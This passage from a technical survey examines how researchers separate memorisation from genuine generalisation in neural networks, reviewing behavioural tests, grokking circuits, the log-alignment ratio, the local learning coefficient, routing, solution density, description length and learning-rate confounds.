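They then applied it to Llama and OPT, two families of open models. Of the passages that the simple test labelled as memorised in the largest models, 55% to 90% failed the prior-aware test. Even in a collection of passages that each occurred only once in the training data, about 40% had endings that count as common under the metric. The share of apparent memorisation that passed the prior-aware test generally fell as models grew. These figures depend on the threshold n, which the researchers set separately for each model using text that is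 easy to predict. The method also requires a sample of the training data, and they have not adapted it to post-trained models.

### What each test can exclude

The table summarises the tests. A good score rules out the explanation in tests of a skill, and a high value does so in the three measures of memorisation.

| Test | Explanation it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict between a pattern and the rule | The model relies on that pattern | It relies on a different shortcut |
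| New names and numbers | It memorised the original answers | It memorised the template |
| Newly written questions | It memorised the test questions | It uses a shortcut that works on new questions too |
| Several wordings of one question | Its success depends on one wording | It memorised the answer in a form that works with any wording |
| Longer inputs | Its method works only at familiar lengths | It uses a shortcut that works at any length |
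| New combinations of familiar parts | It stored each combination separately | It needs only one of the parts to answer |
| Exposure of a planted code | The high probability is luck or general knowledge | How well it remembers ordinary text |
| Counterfactual memorisation | It would have predicted the passage anyway | Whether it also knows a general rule |
| Prior-aware memorisation | The ending is merely common | The ending follows from the beginning by a rule |

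Combining tests narrows the possible causes. If a model does well on new numbers and newly written problems but fails when a problem contains a misleading clause, memorised answers are an unlikely cause and a shortcut is more plausible. These inferences assume that the training and testing code is sound, which comparing free generation with the loss can help to check.

The main weakness of all these tests is that they can leak their answers or contain new shortcuts. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a benchmark whose supposedly neutral evidence files included notes about what was missing, which was what the model had to discover, so simple systems reached the highest possible score. Two tasks in another benchmark involved programming mistakes so well known that the models had probably memorised the solutions.

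Keeping the questions private reduces the risk of leaks. Zhang and colleagues initially withheld GSM1k, and Kelly and colleagues released only about 20% of their prompts. But private questions can still contain a shortcut. In the test of plausible claims, every true claim sounds false and every false one sounds true, so a model that always chose the less plausible answer would score 100% without knowing any facts. Adding true claims that sound true and false claims that sound false would expose that strategy.

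## Signals inside the model that separate memorising from general rules

Someone has to think of each behavioural test in advance, but many measurements inside the model need only the training data. Some may also change before the model's answers do. These measurements work best when researchers already know what the general rule looks like inside the network.

### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon fitted all the training sums, but its accuracy on the rest approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

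The finished network treats addition as rotation. It places each number on a circle, as on a clock with 113 hours, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It does this on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle. For two numbers with angles A and B, it combines these using identities from school trigonometry, such as

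$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\,\cos B - \sin A\,\sin B$$

It then gives each possible answer c a score of approximately

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where α_k is the weight of each frequency. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer, so the terms add up there and partly cancel elsewhere.

This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With frequency 14 alone, an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. With all five frequencies equally weighted, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

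The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the ten directions that carry these sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27 nats, which is worse than guessing evenly among 113 answers (4.73 nats). Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Together, these results are strong evidence that the network uses this formula to add.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Knowing the method, Nanda and colleagues could measure how far the network had developed it at any point in training. A Fourier transform splits the network's scores z into waves of different frequencies. Let z_key be the part made up of the five key frequencies and z_rest everything else. Then

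$$L_{\text{restricted}} = \text{loss using only } z_{\text{key}}, \qquad L_{\text{excluded}} = \text{training loss using only } z_{\text{rest}}$$

Restricted loss is low if the circle method works well by itself. Excluded loss is low if the network can still fit its training sums without that method, which means it has memorised them.

| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
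|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the two new measures show the network gradually replacing memorised answers with the circle method, while the ordinary loss curves show no change. Test loss drops only at the end, when weight decay removes the memorised answers that were still interfering.

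No one could have used these measures to monitor the original run, because the key frequencies come from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the measures also don't indicate when the sudden improvement will come.

The method transfers poorly even to similar tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) finds that restricted loss is much higher than full loss on modular subtraction, because the network also depends on frequencies outside the key set. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studies networks that learn other group operations, describes Fourier transforms as specific to modular addition. Nobody has a comparable description of how a large language model does most of its tasks, so researchers have looked for measures that don't require one.

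### Counting the directions a model uses

One idea is that a general rule needs fewer independent directions in the model's internal state than a collection of memorised answers. Shehper and Vaswani (2026), in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, measure this in the last layer, which turns a list of n internal numbers into a score for every token. If W is that layer's table of parameters and X a batch of inputs to it, the log-alignment ratio is

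$$\text{LAR} = \log_n \frac{\lVert WX\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert X\rVert}$$

where ‖·‖ is the root-mean-square size of the entries. The ratio is large when the inputs lie along the directions that the layer amplifies most. It can also be written as

$$\text{LAR} = 1 + \tfrac12 \log_n \sum_i p_i q_i$$

Here p_i is the share of the layer's strength in direction i, and q_i is the share of the inputs' strength in that direction. If both are spread evenly over the same k directions, the sum is 1/k, so

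$$k = n^{2(1-\text{LAR})}$$

For n = 128, a LAR of 0.5 corresponds to all 128 directions, 0.65 to about 30 and 0.72 to about 15. The calculation uses quantities that the model already computes in training, so it adds almost no computation.

Shehper and Vaswani trained two-layer transformers on the 12 tasks from Power and colleagues' grokking experiments. LAR started near 0.5, dipped briefly, then rose and settled between 0.6 and 0.72. LAR was lower when a network had just memorised its training data than when it generalised. In networks that had grokked, the number of directions calculated from LAR at the end of training was typically within about three of a direct count. Just after memorisation, the calculated number was off by about 25.

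Networks that grokked finished with an LAR above 0.65, and the others finished at or below that value. But LAR also rose in the networks that never grokked, so a rising value during training does not show that a network will generalise. The 0.65 threshold was derived from these same runs, and new tasks might need a different one.

*Less is More* (2025) reports a similar pattern with another measure, the local dimension of the model's internal representations of its training data. On modular addition, this dimension rose for the first few thousand steps, then dropped significantly in the runs that grokked.

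### The same measure in a 3-billion-parameter model

Shehper and Vaswani also tested LAR on language models with three billion parameters. They trained each model on two billion tokens but varied the size of the data set from 200 million to 100 billion tokens, so models with the smallest set saw the same text about ten times. With the largest data set, LAR peaked at about 0.68, declined slowly and then levelled off. LAR fell more steeply in models that overfitted. The table gives the fall in LAR between steps 3,001 and 4,000 of a 10,000-step run for two optimisers.

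| Size of data set | Adam: fall in LAR | Adam: overfitted by the end | Muon: fall in LAR | Muon: overfitted by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 0.0011 | No | 0.0030 | No |
| 800 million | 0.0008 | No | 0.0021 | Yes |
| 400 million | 0.0035 | Yes | 0.0094 | Yes |
| 200 million | 0.0076 | Yes | 0.0258 | Yes |

The decline steepened before held-out loss reached its minimum, and the difference in LAR from the 100-billion-token run had much the same shape as the generalisation gap. The design is fairly strong because each optimiser used the same learning rate for every data set, so at any given step the compared runs differed only in their data.

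The warning was not always early or clear. With Muon and 800 million tokens, LAR was falling more slowly than in the healthy run at this stage, and its decline became clearly steeper only after about step 5,000. With Adam and 800 million tokens, LAR fell faster than normal late in training, but the model did not overfit within the 10,000 steps. The model may have been about to overfit, or the faster decline may have been a false alarm.

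LAR also has no universal threshold. It peaked at only about 0.56 in models that use the same table of parameters for reading and predicting tokens, so a developer would need a healthy run of the same design for comparison.

LAR also failed to reflect a difference in quality unrelated to overfitting. Keeping the learning rate constant instead of lowering it gave a final loss of 1.80 rather than 1.75, but hardly changed LAR. The experiment therefore supports using LAR as a substitute for held-out loss that takes little compute when checking for overfitting. It does not show that LAR can detect a missing skill that held-out loss does not reveal. Shehper and Vaswani describe their evidence as correlational because they did not test whether changing LAR directly would prevent overfitting.

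### How much room a solution leaves

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how freely the parameters can change before the loss gets worse. Memorising many separate answers should constrain the parameters tightly, whereas a simple rule may leave much of the network free to change.

Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Ignoring a slowly changing factor,

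$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

and λ is the LLC. In the simplest case, each direction that raises the loss adds ½ to λ, and each direction that leaves it unchanged adds nothing. Intermediate cases exist too. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, compare the losses w₁² + w₂² and w₁²w₂⁴, for which λ is 1 and ¼. Making the tolerance 16 times smaller shrinks the first region 16-fold but the second only by half.

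Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large network. Lau and colleagues instead start from the trained parameters w* and take many small, noisy training steps while a penalty keeps the parameters close to w*. If the training set has n examples, they estimate

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\ln n}\left(\text{average loss during the noisy steps} - \text{loss at } w^*\right)$$

With 10,000 examples and an average rise of 0.05 nats, the estimate is about 54. The method was checked on simplified networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which the true value is known.

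They then trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum (which carries over more of each previous update) all gave a lower LLC and higher test accuracy, even though most networks reached a training loss near zero. The LLC therefore distinguished between networks with similar training losses. But each comparison changed a training setting that could have affected both the LLC and the accuracy, so these results do not show that the LLC adds information beyond the setting itself.

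*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) applied the local learning coefficient (LLC) to grokking in two-layer networks that learn modular addition. LLC estimates from the training data tracked the onset of generalisation and varied with how severe the grokking was.

They derived formulas for the LLC of these networks as well. For addition modulo p, each hidden unit has 3p parameters. One combination of them has no effect, because enlarging the unit's input weights and shrinking its output weights to match leaves the result unchanged. A typical solution that uses K distinct units therefore has

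$$\lambda = \frac{K(3p-1)}{2}$$

as long as K is not too large. With p = 97, each unit adds 145. In an invented example, a solution with 100 distinct units would have an LLC of 14,500, while one that needed only 50 would have 7,250.

Under the theory behind the LLC, if two solutions have comparable training losses, the one with the lower LLC eventually becomes more probable as the amount of data grows. This does not predict when a network will move from one solution to another, since in grokking the amount of data stays fixed while training continues. Cullen and colleagues treat the timing as a separate question and study it with experiments.

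### Routing in a mixture-of-experts model

Li and colleagues studied which experts (subnetworks) each layer of OLMoE uses, a signal that exists only in mixture-of-experts models. They expected expert use to become more alike across passages as the model developed methods that several passages could share.

For each passage, they listed the experts in every layer from most to least used, stopping when the list covered 70% of the routing weight. They joined the lists into one sequence s and measured

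$$D(s_i, s_j) = \text{fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn } s_i \text{ into } s_j$$

The other measure compares neighbouring layers for a single passage. Each layer ℓ has a vector e_ℓ, which averages the vectors the router uses to represent its experts, weighted by how much the passage uses them. Smooth routing gives a high average of

$$\frac{\cos(e_\ell, e_{\ell+1})}{\max_\ell \cos(e_\ell, e_{\ell+1})}$$

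The paper's formula subtracts this average from one, so smoother routing gets a lower score. The correlations the paper reports make sense only with the opposite sign.

After the loss on a group of passages had settled, the distance between the passages' routes kept shrinking, most steeply in the early layers, but it grew in the last layer. Across checkpoints in four subject areas, the correlation with benchmark accuracy was −0.93 to −0.98 for this distance and 0.92 to 0.99 for smoothness. For validation loss, the correlation ranged from −0.58 to 0.55.

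These figures are much weaker evidence than they look. They come only from checkpoints after accuracy had begun its steady rise. In mathematics, the reported rank correlation of 0.949 is what four checkpoints in perfect order would give if two had equal accuracy, so it was probably calculated from about four points. An unrelated measure would order four such checkpoints equally well one time in 12. Anything that increases throughout training, such as the number of steps, would do so every time. The routing result is an interesting description of how a seven-billion-parameter model changes, but it does not establish a way to forecast capability.

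### How many random changes improve a task

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, ask whether slightly better versions of a model lie close to its present parameters θ. They add random noise to all the parameters at once and test the result. Solution density is the share of these random changes that raise the score s by at least m:

$$\delta(m) = P\left[s(\theta+\epsilon) \ge s(\theta)+m\right], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

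The noise level σ was 0.005. The margin m matters because noise that changed a few answers at random, without overall harm, would leave the score at least as high as before in about half of all attempts.

The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Almost every change to the small models made them perform worse, but the density of changes that helped rose steadily with model size, including for improvements of five percentage points. The successful changes were mostly specialised. In a test of 500 random changes on seven tasks, those that helped most with one task tended to hurt others, and this specialisation also increased with model size.

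Solution density could help explain why a model with a mediocre score improves quickly after a little post-training. It is less useful for separating memorising from general rules, because measuring it requires a scored task and so has the same weaknesses as benchmarks. Gan and Isola also found that part of the improvement came from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

A low density is also ambiguous. In a small experiment, networks learned to continue curves and were tested on straight lines. An untrained network had no good solutions nearby, while one trained on many kinds of curve had plenty. A network trained only on lines also had none, because it was already almost perfect and no change could improve it.

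### Description length

A general rule is also a short description of the data. A table of every sum of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, while the method of addition fits on half a page. The LLC is directly related to description length, since specifying the parameters takes about λ more bits when an already small tolerance is halved. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) notes that researchers also estimate simplicity with compression-based measures.

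Prequential coding avoids describing the parameters at all. It trains the model on the examples in order and charges for each new example before the model learns from it:

$$\text{description length} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(x_i \mid \text{model trained on } x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A model that only memorises must guess every new answer, which takes 1 bit each time and 1,000 bits in total. A model that guesses the first 100 answers, then learns a rule and needs only 0.1 bits for each of the other 900, takes 190 bits in total.

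When a language model sees each passage once, its loss on a batch just before the update is already that batch's prequential code length. The total code length is the area under the loss curve, so learning early lowers it, as does finishing with a low loss.

Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate this total into structure and unpredictability. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from the data. One way to estimate it is to take the area between the loss curve and the final loss:

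$$\text{epiplexity} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(L_i - L_{\text{final}}\right)$$

For the model that finds the rule, this gives 100 × 0.9 = 90 bits of structure. The other 100 bits come from the 0.1 bits of uncertainty that remain on each of the 1,000 questions. Random labels have zero epiplexity because a model that sees each example once never gets better at predicting the labels.

Epiplexity describes what a given kind of learner can learn from a data set, so it may be more helpful for choosing training data than for diagnosing one checkpoint. Learning a shortcut also improves the score on both measures. A cue that predicts 95% of the answers reduces the code length for each new question to about 0.29 bits, which makes the description much shorter. The LLC may have the same weakness, since a shortcut is often simpler than the rule.

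### Learning rate as a rival explanation

A new measure can also seem to work because it reflects something much simpler, such as the learning rate. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested their own measure against simple alternatives.

Researchers made tiny changes to a 77-million-parameter language model at different checkpoints, then trained the changed and unchanged copies on the same batches. A change of one part in 100,000 at step 2,000 altered 35.7% of the model's top predictions after 200 more steps, while its validation loss stayed almost the same. The same change at step 4,000 had very little effect.

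To identify such sensitive checkpoints in advance, they calculated how a small disturbance would develop over K simulated optimiser steps:

$$S = \frac{\ln g}{K}$$

The disturbance is reset to a standard size before the last step, and g is its relative size after that step. This size includes changes in the parameters, the next update and the optimiser's scaling. For this model, K was 3.

They then compared the score with ordinary statistics at ten checkpoints of one run. The table shows how well each measure correlated with the eventual difference between the two copies' updates and with how fast that difference grew.

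| Statistic at the checkpoint | Final difference | Growth of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.984 | 0.872 |
| Size of the update | 0.979 | 0.892 |
| Proposed sensitivity score | 0.640 | 0.731 |
| Size of the gradient | −0.229 | −0.177 |

The learning rate, which the developer sets in advance, predicted both outcomes better than the score did. After the researchers accounted for learning rate and update size, the score still correlated with growth at 0.69, but with ten checkpoints this could be chance (p = 0.057). When they trained predictors on some runs and tested them on a complete run they had left out, adding the score to simple statistics made two of four predictions slightly better and two slightly worse.

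The outcome in this study was how far two copies drift apart, not how well a model generalises. The problem it exposes is more general, however. Suppose a signal has a correlation of 0.90 with the learning rate, and capability has a correlation of 0.95 with it. Even if the signal and capability have no other connection, their correlation will be

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855.

Training time can have the same effect, as in the routing study. To control for this, researchers can compare checkpoints at the same step and learning rate, or check whether the signal improves a prediction that already uses both.

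Earlier research on image networks also found measures of generalisation unreliable. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared over 40 proposed measures across more than 10,000 networks trained with systematically varied settings. Some well-known measures based on parameter size tended to predict better generalisation for networks that generalised worse. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argued that a measure could do well on average yet fail completely under particular conditions, and found none that was reliable under all the conditions tested.

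### Which signals predict and which only accompany

A signal is a predictor if researchers can calculate it before the outcome and it forecasts the outcome in runs they did not use to develop it. Liu and colleagues applied this test to whole training runs, and their score brought no consistent benefit. The evidence for the other signals is mostly that they change at about the same time as generalisation, or shortly before it in the runs where researchers discovered the pattern. A sudden change in one of them is a reason to run a behavioural test, which is still needed to show whether the model has generalised.

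| Signal | Models tested | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted and excluded loss | Small transformers on modular arithmetic | Change thousands of epochs before test loss, but require the finished network's frequencies |
| Log-alignment ratio, grokking | Two-layer transformers | Accompanies generalisation, but also rises without it |
| Log-alignment ratio, pretraining | 3 billion parameters | Often gives early warning of overfitting; no threshold tested on new runs |
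| Local learning coefficient | Two-layer networks and ResNet18 | Accompanies generalisation; training settings may explain the ResNet18 result |
| Routing measures | One model with 7 billion parameters | Accompany rising benchmark scores at a handful of checkpoints |
| Solution density | 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | Accompanies model size; requires a scored task |
| Sensitivity score | 77 million parameters, with a smaller test at about 1.5 billion | Predicts how far copies drift apart, but less well than the learning rate |
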